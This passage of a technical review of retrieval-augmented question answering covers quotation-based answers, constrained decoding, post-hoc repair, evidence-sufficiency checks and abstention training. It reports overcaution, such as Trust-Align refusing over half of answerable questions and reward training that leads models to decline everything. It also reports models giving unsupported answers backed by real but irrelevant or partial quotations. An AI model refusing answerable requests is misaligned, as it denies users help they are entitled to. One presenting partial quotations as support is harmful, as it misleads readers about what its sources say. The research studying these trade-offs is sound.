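| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4, sources found afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini app | 48 | 17% |

The drop from quotation to entailed answers was only about 5 points. The large drop came with the two systems that could add citations after writing the answer, and most of their unsupported sentences had no citation.

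Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, because they had to compare the wording as well as the context. Quotation saves less time over a whole answer, since quoted answers are much longer than entailed ones.

Making answers easier to check helps only the users who check them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's users were the most active, yet hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was still high on most platforms.

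Quoted answers serve readers less well for some questions than for others. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer described an Argentine director and a British one but left out the conclusion, "no", which the entailed answer included. About half of the low-rated quoted answers to such questions gave the facts without the conclusion. For the third-grader questions, the usual problem was unsuitable language, and for medical questions it was length. Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where the reader draws the conclusions, and paraphrased or entailed answers for tasks such as simplifying medical records.

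GPT-4 and the Gemini app of August and September 2024 are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with newer models. In the closest later test, *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 recent models to support their claims with exact quotations but did not compare different styles of answer.

### Three kinds of abstention

Worledge and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a system declined to answer:

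- **The model declined although its sources answered the question.** This is a false refusal.
- **The search found no sources that answered the question, and the model declined.** This is a correct abstention by the answering component.
- **The search found nothing to cite for an answer that the model had already written.** This can only happen in a system that looks for sources afterwards.

On 300 questions with passages from a Google search, the systems that wrote from sources declined to answer 44 times, 12 times for the first reason and 32 for the second. They never declined on 300 questions with passages known to contain the answer. GPT-4 with citations added afterwards declined 32 of the same 600 questions, 25 of them because the search found nothing to cite. Gemini declined 55, for unknown reasons.

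These figures do not measure how often a system answered when it should have declined. One question asked whom Cora married in the television series *Once Upon a Time*, and the search found no passage with the answer. The quoted system replied that Cora "seizes her moment at a masquerade ball" and charms a prince into asking her to dance. The quotation is real but does not answer the question. Of 40 low-rated quoted answers to Google searches, 11 failed because the search had not found suitable sources. The prompt may have contributed to such answers, because it told GPT-4 that the sources should be sufficient and that exceptions would be rare.

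### How a model can invent a quotation

In the quoted system, software matched each quotation against the passages. A model that only receives an instruction to quote has no such check.

*SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used format for these mixed answers, called semi-extractive. The model copies names, dates and factual statements from several passages, puts each copied span in square brackets with the number of its source, and writes only the connecting words itself. The paper's dataset, QuoteSum, has 4,009 human-written answers to 1,376 questions with more than one answer, such as who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*.

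They score an answer by combining its overall similarity to a human-written one (ROUGE-L) with the F1 of its marked quotations:

score = √(ROUGE-L × quotation F1)

The best model trained on QuoteSum scored 78.6, compared with 66.2 for Google's PaLM 2 with five worked examples. PaLM 2 often copied text without marking it as a quotation, which lowered its score. People could still rate its semi-extractive answers more than twice as fast, per word, as they could rate free text with citations. They also judged the semi-extractive answers more correct, though slightly less fluent.

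The brackets do not guarantee that the text between them is a quotation, because they are ordinary tokens and the model still chooses each token after "[" by its probability. A likely phrase can replace the one in the passage. In one example, a passage about air traffic controllers described a test open to "anyone irrespective of experience", but Qwen3 4B put "anyone in the general public" in brackets.

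A standard way to control a model's output is to use a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that a grammar fixed in advance can enforce a format but cannot require the output to repeat the input. Such a grammar could make the model close every bracket, but it could not make the text inside the brackets match a passage, because it was written before the passage was known. To guarantee a match, the software has to consult the passages while the model writes.

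### Constrained Hybrid Decoding

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Signé, Moreno and colleagues, presents Constrained Hybrid Decoding, a five-step method for mixing quotation with written text, designed for fields such as aircraft maintenance.

1. The model writes freely until it produces "[", which switches the software to quotation mode.
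2. The software finds the permitted next tokens. If *S* is the quotation so far, a token *v* is permitted when *S* followed by *v* appears as continuous text in at least one passage.
3. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, except for the closing bracket. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of zero and divides the full probability among the tokens that remain.
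4. The model chooses one of the remaining tokens, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. When the model produces "]", free writing resumes. If the passage ends first, the software closes the bracket itself. The model cannot end its reply inside a quotation.

Suppose the only passage is "Iron horse armor gives 5 points. Golden horse armor gives 7 points", each word is one token, and a player asks about copper. The model writes "Copper horse armor gives [". Any word in the passage may start the quotation, but "8" may not. With invented probabilities, the masking works like this:

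| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "8" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "7" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "5" | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| "]" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the model chooses "7", it can only continue with "points" or close the bracket. The reply becomes "Copper horse armor gives [7 points]". The quotation is exact, but the answer is as unsupported as 8 points would have been. If the player had asked about golden horse armor, the same masking would have changed an incorrect 8 to the correct 7.

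Signé and colleagues write that they know of no earlier mixed system that enforces exact quotation in this way. But *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which introduced the GopherCite system, describes nearly the same mechanism in an appendix. GopherCite switches between free writing and quotation at special tokens, and masks any token that would break the match with its documents. According to *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), later methods that reuse source text were mostly meant to make writing faster or better, not to copy exactly.

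### Exact quotations and correct ones

Signé and colleagues compared their method with the SEMQA format, which prompts the model to quote but uses no masking. The table shows the share of quotations that appeared word for word in the supplied passages.

| Model | Medical questions: instruction only | Medical questions: masking | Aviation questions: instruction only | Aviation questions: masking |
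|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.1% | 99.2% | 76.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 62.4% | 100% | 95.8% | 100% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that exact quotation falls below 40% in technical domains is based on a single result, Mistral Nemo's 37.1% on medical questions. On the aviation questions, which are closer to the intended use, the same format reached 76% to 96%. Masking fell slightly short of 100% because a model sometimes produces the bracket and the first letter of a word as one token, such as "[S", which does not trigger quotation mode.

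Masking had much less effect on whether the model quoted the right text. On the aviation questions, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference rose from 17.7% to 19.4% for Llama and hardly changed for the other two models. Masking helped more on one set of multiple-choice medical questions, where Mistral Nemo's share rose from 30.9% to 41.5%. At least 98% of the quotations from NEST, an earlier method that copies text to save time, were verbatim on the aviation questions, but they were often fragments such as "to" or "operated", and only 4% to 17% matched the reference.

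Masking had little effect on fluency. Averaged over four test settings, ROUGE-L changed by between −0.011 and +0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on response time was larger. On medical questions with long passages, an answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with masking and 1.6 to 2.5 without. Signé and colleagues attribute the delay to the number of quotations, but the amount of text matters too, since adding four distracting passages to the aviation questions raised Llama's time with masking from 0.8 to 4.2 seconds.

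### The decision to answer

Of the 1,420 aviation questions, 24.6% are unanswerable. These come from SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable ones. The models were prompted to reply "No answer" when the context was insufficient.

Signé and colleagues describe the models' ability to abstain as strong, with F1 scores of at least 0.88. But these scores measure how well the models identify answerable questions, and a system that answered every question would score 0.86. The paper's accuracy and recall figures allow a rough estimate of how many unanswerable questions each model declined.

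| Model | One passage: instruction only | One passage: masking | Five passages: instruction only | Five passages: masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral Nemo | 41% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 54% | 50% | 51% |

With five passages, the models quoted perfectly or nearly perfectly, but still answered about half to four-fifths of the questions they should have declined.

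Masking hardly affected Llama and Qwen, but Mistral Nemo declined to answer less often with it, especially when given one passage. This may be because it sometimes opened a bracket before writing "No answer". Without masking, it could complete that reply, but with masking it had to quote the passage or close the bracket. The drop may also be partly random, since the models sampled their tokens and the results average only two runs.

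### The text around the quotation

The guarantee covers only the text inside the brackets. In "Copper horse armor gives [7 points]", the false part is the link between copper and the number, which the model wrote itself. The model could also have written "8 points" without brackets.

Zhang and colleagues' test of recent models shows how much this unquoted text matters once models can quote accurately. They asked 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told the models to follow each claim with an exact quotation. Without any masking, 11 of the 14 models gave exact quotations for more than 90% of their claims. All of Claude Opus 5's 1,065 quotations matched the source, apart from a few differences in formatting. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was only 69%. Masking is therefore most useful for small models like those that Signé and colleagues used.

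Exact quotations often supported only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. In one case, Opus recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation supported only the aspirin and did not mention the week.

Most of these gaps were incomplete quotations, not fabrications. When a language model searched the guideline sections Opus had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A reader who saw only the quotations could not have told an incomplete quotation from a fabrication. All the questions were answerable, and Zhang and colleagues expect that performance could be lower when the evidence is missing.

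### Repairing an answer after it is written

Software can also correct unsupported claims after the model has written its answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat compared three ways of doing this on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. The software split the answers into 7,926 claims. Qwen 2.5 32B then judged whether the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims fell below the threshold for support.

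The first method deletes these claims. The second tries to replace each one with text from the source, and deletes it if the replacement fails another check. The third has a language model rewrite the claim, and falls back on replacement, then deletion. For example, one claim gave a woman's arrest date and said she could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both details, while replacement and rewriting kept the supported one.

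| Repair | Text kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content: Qwen | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% |
| Replace | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% |

Deletion removed the most unsupported content and the most text. More than half of the answers still failed afterwards, but the judges were unreliable. A third judge, Gemma 2 27B, flagged unsupported content in more than 94% of answers regardless of the repair method. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

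The repair software also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers, out of 916, in which human annotators had found no unsupported content. Deletion left 74.6% of their text and rewriting left 90.0%. These edits probably happened because the claim check was too strict. It caught 86% of the claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, but they had not marked 60% of the claims it flagged. Some of the edits may have been justified, because the annotators could have missed errors.

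The experiment has no separate results for unanswerable questions, but the three methods would treat a near-miss differently. If the whole answer is "Copper horse armor gives 8 points", deletion leaves nothing, which amounts to abstaining. Replacement could insert "Golden horse armor gives 7 points", which would pass the check without answering the question.

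## Checking the evidence first and training models to decline

A system can delete an unsupported answer after the model has written it, or it can decide to decline earlier. Separate software can check whether the passages contain an answer, or developers can train the model itself to decline when the passages contain none.

### Why a similarity cutoff misses near-misses

The outside check that needs the least extra computation uses the similarity scores that an embedding search already produces. The software can decline to answer whenever the best passage scores below a set minimum. This minimum has to apply to the similarity score itself, not to a merged score from two searches, which depends only on ranks.

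Suppose a system with the *Minecraft* wiki receives three questions, with these invented similarities:

| Question | Closest passage | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "How much notice must a landlord give?" | Trading with villagers | 0.31 |
| "My horse keeps dying, is the leather stuff any good?" | Horse armor | 0.64 |
| "How many armor points does copper horse armor give?" | Horse armor | 0.80 |

A similarity cutoff of 0.5 stops the out-of-scope question about landlords but lets the copper question through. Raising the cutoff to 0.81 would stop the copper question, but it would also stop the leather question, which the page does answer. Similarity indicates only whether a passage is on the question's topic, and the passage for a near-miss question is on topic even though it doesn't contain the answer.

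The word count that Chen and colleagues tried on SQuAD 2.0 failed in this way. They also tested a more elaborate relevance score, UPR, though not a cutoff on embedding similarity. UPR measures the probability a language model assigns to the question when given a passage. By the same ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, UPR scored 0.946 on new Wikipedia articles, for which many unanswerable questions name something absent from the passage, but only 0.699 on SQuAD 2.0.

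### The three readers in RINSE

RINSE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, scores whether the passages are sufficient before any model writes an answer. It sums the scores of three components, called readers, each aimed at a different way passages can fall short.

The content reader checks whether the passages cover every part of the question. It cuts the question into overlapping pieces of four tokens and finds the best match for each piece in the passages. It scores matches by the number of shared words, giving rare words more weight, and with a reranker, a 118-million-parameter model that scores relevance. A small logistic model then turns the pattern of matches into one score. For the copper question, the pieces containing "copper" should match poorly.

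The span reader checks whether any passage contains an answer. It is an extractive model of the kind Devlin and colleagues designed, built on RoBERTa with 125 million parameters. For each passage, it subtracts the null score from the score of the best span, and keeps the highest difference. An ordinary extractive system would use this difference to decide whether to return the span, whereas RINSE uses only the difference and not the span itself.

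The latent reader checks whether the passages together contain enough information to answer the question. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, processes the question and the five most relevant passages at once without generating any text. The software then measures how far one of the model's hidden states lies along a direction that separated sufficient from insufficient passages in the training data. This is the kind of answerability signal that Huq and colleagues found in hidden states, but it comes from a different model than the one that writes the answer.

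Raw scores tend to rise with the number of passages. The span reader, for instance, keeps its highest result, and 20 passages give it more chances of a high one than five do. RINSE therefore subtracts the score expected for a set of that size before adding the readers together:

*s* = Σ (*h* − *c*(*n*) − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *h* is a reader's raw score, *n* is the number of passages and *c*(*n*) = *α* + *β* log(1 + *n*) is the size correction. Subtracting the mean *μ* and dividing by the standard deviation *σ* puts the three readers on the same scale. If *β* were 1, going from five passages to 20 would increase the correction by log 21 − log 6, or about 1.25.

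The training sets had at most 22 passages, and this formula subtracted too much for larger sets. Chen and colleagues therefore padded training examples with passages from other questions, which makes a set larger without changing whether it is sufficient, and learned a flatter curve from the padded examples. This and a change to the latent reader raised the score on NeoQA, whose sets have up to 120 passages, from 0.673 to 0.773.

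With invented scores, the sum works like this:

| Question | Content | Span | Latent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper horse armor, not on the page | −1.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Leather horse armor, on the page | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The 7 points for golden horse armor lead the span reader to the wrong decision, but the other two outweigh it, and a threshold of 0 gives the right decision for both questions.

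NeoQA shows the same weakness in practice. Its news articles still contain plausible answers after the needed fact is removed, and the span reader scored 0.508 on them, close to chance. The content reader alone scored 0.799, better than the full sum. But removing any one reader lowered the average across all six datasets.

### From ranking pairs to stopping answers

The table compares RINSE with Self-RAG, the best of ten earlier methods, and with GPT-6 Luna, a leading model prompted with Joren and colleagues' instructions for judging sufficiency. The Self-RAG score comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that rates the relevance of each passage.

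| Dataset | RINSE | Self-RAG | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.684 | 0.752 | 0.799 |
| IIRC | 0.926 | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| NeoQA | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| HotpotQA | 0.853 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| MuSiQue | 0.813 | 0.759 | 0.788 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.973 | 0.939 | 0.864 |
| **Average** | **0.837** | **0.746** | **0.784** |

RINSE did worst on the near-misses of SQuAD 2.0, and some of its best results are on datasets with strong giveaways. On IIRC pairs with the same number of passages on both sides, its score fell to 0.773, almost identical to Luna's 0.774. On HotpotQA pairs with equal word coverage, RINSE still led 0.776 to 0.709, so the giveaways do not explain its whole lead. It also stayed slightly ahead of Luna, 0.813 to 0.800, when the passages came from two real search methods instead of artificial edits.

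The scoring also favours RINSE because it counts each tie as half correct. Luna output only yes or no, so it gave both versions in a pair the same label in 26% to 57% of cases, while RINSE gives a graded score and seldom ties. But a working system gets only one set of passages for each question, so it must compare RINSE's score with a fixed threshold, which is harder than ranking two versions of the same case.

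Chen and colleagues also tested this by placing RINSE in front of the 12 models whose abstention they had measured. The average share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE therefore blocked about a fifth of the answers given without sufficient passages and about a tenth of those given with them. The benefit is much smaller than one might expect from an average of 0.837.

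If 20 of every 100 questions are unanswerable, at these rates RINSE gives 2.5 fewer unsupported answers and about 6.2 fewer answers to answerable questions. If all the unsupported answers it removes were wrong and all the other answers it removes were right, RINSE would be worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A different threshold would change both reductions.

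RINSE's check took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, less than any of the 12 models took to produce a short answer, although the slowest 5% of questions took at least 603 milliseconds. Because the check runs first, it also cut the models' generation time by 13.3%.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

RINSE does not account for the answering model's parametric knowledge. If a system is allowed to use that knowledge, declining whenever the passages are insufficient loses many correct answers. In Joren and colleagues' study, about 44% of HotpotQA's development questions had sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 67.5% of those correctly, and 49.4% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, that is about 30 correct answers with sufficient context and 28 without, so this rule would lose nearly half of the correct answers.

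Their alternative, selective generation, combines a sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge repeatedly whether its answer was correct. This would have been too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each. The sufficiency label came from FLAMe, a model with 24 billion parameters, which read the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens. The context counted as sufficient if any chunk was, so the label can be wrong when the necessary facts are in different chunks.

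A logistic regression then estimates the chance that the answer is right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *d* × sufficient)))

"Sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the regression learns *a*, *b* and *d* from questions with known answers. With invented values of −2, 3 and 1, the estimates are:

| Confidence | Passages sufficient? | P(correct) | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
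| 0.9 | Yes | 0.85 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.9 | No | 0.67 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | Answer | Decline |
| 0.5 | No | 0.38 | Decline | Decline |

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should raise the accuracy of the remaining answers. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy over confidence alone at the same coverage by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B at its most selective settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage.

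For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence already predicted most of the errors, so the label could add little.

The method's main limitation for document-based systems, shown in the second row of the table, is that it can accept a confident answer that the passages do not support. This happens because the regression predicts whether an answer is correct, not whether it is grounded. A company that requires every answer to come from its documents would have to reject these answers, which lowers coverage. The method also saves no generation time, since it needs the model's answer before it can decide.

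### Training on "I don't know"

Developers can also change the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on questions paired with the desired replies, which makes those replies more probable. Some of the replies can be "I don't know".

Joren and colleagues tried this with Mistral 7B. They took 2,000 questions with passages and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know", choosing the 400 either at random or from questions with insufficient context. The results on MuSiQue were:

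| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 400 random answers replaced | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 400 answers with insufficient context replaced | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The models trained on "I don't know" abstained less than the untrained model, probably because only 400 of the 2,000 training examples had that answer and the other 1,600 kept their original ones. In the HotpotQA version of the experiment, about 1,120 of the questions would have had insufficient context, so about 720 of these kept their original answers. Training therefore taught the model to answer in most of the cases where it should have declined. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever version of each model gave the most correct answers, which works against abstention.

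### Preference pairs and rewards

Preference training shows the model a good and a bad reply to the same prompt. In direct preference optimization, a common method, the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(*β* × (Δ_good − Δ_bad))

where Δ is how much the log-probability of a reply has risen since training began, *β* is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by making the good reply more probable relative to the bad one.

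*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) presents Trust-Align, a method that builds its pairs in four steps.

1. The researchers collected about 10,000 questions with known answers and found five supporting documents for each.
2. They combined the questions with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents, which gave about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable ones, they chose documents that resembled the supporting ones but did not help to answer the question.
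3. The good reply was a refusal if the documents supported none of the known answer's claims. Otherwise, GPT-4 wrote an answer from the supported claims, with citations.
4. The bad reply was a real mistake by a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. It made mistakes on about 41,000 prompts, including 13,067 answers where it should have refused and 8,786 refusals where it should have answered. The researchers kept the worst half, about 19,000 pairs.

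Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The model writes several replies to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, learned this way to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing. Its training used no retrieved passages.

Thakur and colleagues compared these models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from, using the *Minecraft* questions and five retrieved passages. The table's false refusal rates for the two original models with the usual prompt are estimates based on their accuracy figures.

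| Model | Correct abstention, unanswerable | False refusal, answerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 33 points |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 53 points |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B, with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 52 points |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 61 points |

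Trust-Align 3B scored very well on unanswerable questions, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was the same as before training, so training made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. The answerable questions it declined were not especially hard, since other models averaged 65.7% accuracy on them, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions.

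The test did not match Trust-Align's training. Song and colleagues trained the model to answer only from the documents, whereas this benchmark also accepts answers from memory, and Thakur and colleagues used their own prompt. Some refusals were also justified because the search missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, but that is far too few to explain a refusal rate of 56%.

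Abstain-R1's result is more encouraging. Correct abstention rose by 52 points. The prompt alone accounts for 40 of them, and training with the same prompt added the other 12 while raising false refusals by only about 3. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training for abstention moves models along the existing trade-off and not beyond it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate while attempting more answerable questions. But Gemini was the best of 27 models, most of them much larger than Abstain-R1, and Abstain-R1 did improve on the model it started from.

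### When rewards teach a model to decline everything

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward for declining can also go wrong during training. Its reward is 1 point for success, *c* for declining and 0 for an error, so trying earns more than declining only if the chance of success is above *c*. A penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer sets the same threshold when *c* = *k*/(*k* + 1), so *c* = 0.8 corresponds to *k* = 4.

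Standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, *p*_S + *c* × *p*_F, where *p*_S is the probability of success and *p*_F the probability of declining. In several experiments, the model ended up declining everything. Once it declines almost every time, the updates that could make it try again become vanishingly small. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E)

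where *p*_E is the probability of an error. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model succeeds 1% of the time, fails 1% of the time and otherwise declines. Raising success to 2% by declining less adds only 0.006 to the expected reward, but adds 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, to the new objective. The logarithm keeps the model from giving up on success.

Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems, with a sentence in each prompt that set the level of caution. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (*c* = 0.8) cut errors from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

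However, the logarithm can lead the model to attempt problems it should decline. If an attempt has a 50% chance of success and *c* is 0.8, the expected reward is highest when the model always declines, but the new objective is highest when it attempts the problem 40% of the time. The AIME results fit this pattern. If the model never declined at the least cautious setting, it solved about 21% of the problems there and 18% at the most cautious setting, which means that about two-thirds of its answers at the most cautious setting were correct. A model that judged its chances well and answered only when at least 80% confident would get at least 80% of its answers right. Overconfidence could also explain the difference, because AIME may be harder than the training problems.

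### Whether training teaches the model about the passages

Chen and colleagues object that training for abstention teaches a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge rather than whether the passages contain an answer. Suppose the passages omit the value for golden horse armor, but the model remembers that it is 7. If training rewards correct answers, it encourages the model to answer 7 even though the passages don't support it.

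The objection fits Arora and colleagues' method well, because the reward depends only on whether the model succeeds and the main experiments supplied no retrieved passages. For mathematics problems, it is right for the model to learn about its own ability. The training also carried over to AbstentionBench, a collection of mostly questions that cannot be answered reliably. There, the most cautious setting scored an F1 of 0.677 for abstention, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. But these results do not show whether the model would decline a question whose answer it remembers but the documents don't contain.

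The objection applies less well to Trust-Align, even though Chen and colleagues extend it to preference training. In Trust-Align, the same question can call for an answer or a refusal, depending on the documents. Trust-Align's poor results on the *Minecraft* questions suggest that a training signal based on the passages is not enough alone. Chen and colleagues also mention GRACE, a reinforcement learning method that includes sufficiency in its reward.

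Their evidence for the objection is indirect. On NeoQA, whose events are invented, four methods that judge a generated answer scored only 0.503 to 0.520 at separating sufficient from insufficient passages. This confirms that a model's answer and its confidence indicate little about whether the passages are sufficient, but none of the four methods involved a model trained to abstain.

Another approach is to remove the knowledge that causes the problem. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The model could then learn language and reasoning but few facts about particular entities. Software replaces the names in each question and its passages in the same way, then restores them in the answer. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary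 models of the same size on the original text.

| SmolLM 1.7B, trained on 10 billion tokens | Ordinary model | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact questions (LAMA), no passages: accuracy | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Google users' questions, retrieved passages: score | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Google users' questions, retrieved passages: abstained | 11% | 19% |
| Google users' questions, optional search: unsupported answers | 21.5% | 13.2% |

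The model without names could recall almost nothing, yet it did better with passages. It abstained more, but its score also rose, so extra caution alone does not explain the gain. Cohen and colleagues' main results do not report abstention separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, so they do not show how well the model recognises missing evidence.

They also tried a form of training to which Chen and colleagues' objection would normally apply. After one round of fine-tuning, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know the answer" for each question a model had got wrong, then trained the model again. Averaged over five model sizes, 73.6% of the answers from models without names were correct, compared with 52.7% for ordinary models. This fits the idea that learning from outcomes works better when a model has little to recall, but models without names were also more accurate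 when the researchers used a simple confidence threshold instead.

These models have at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them separately for each task. Removing names may also leave some facts in the training text. For example, "leather horse armor" does not name a particular person or place, so a model might still learn its value. And developers would have to pretrain a new model, which is far more expensive than adding a check in front of an existing one.

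Chen and colleagues also raise practical objections to abstention training. Developers have to repeat it for every new model, and customers who can use a model only through its provider's interface may be unable to do it at all. Later training can also undo it, and they cite two studies in which training for better reasoning made models abstain less. Arora and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding abstention during that later training could reduce the problem, though they did not test this with documents. Chen and colleagues propose using an outside score such as RINSE's as the reward, which would tie the reward to the passages, but they report no experiment.
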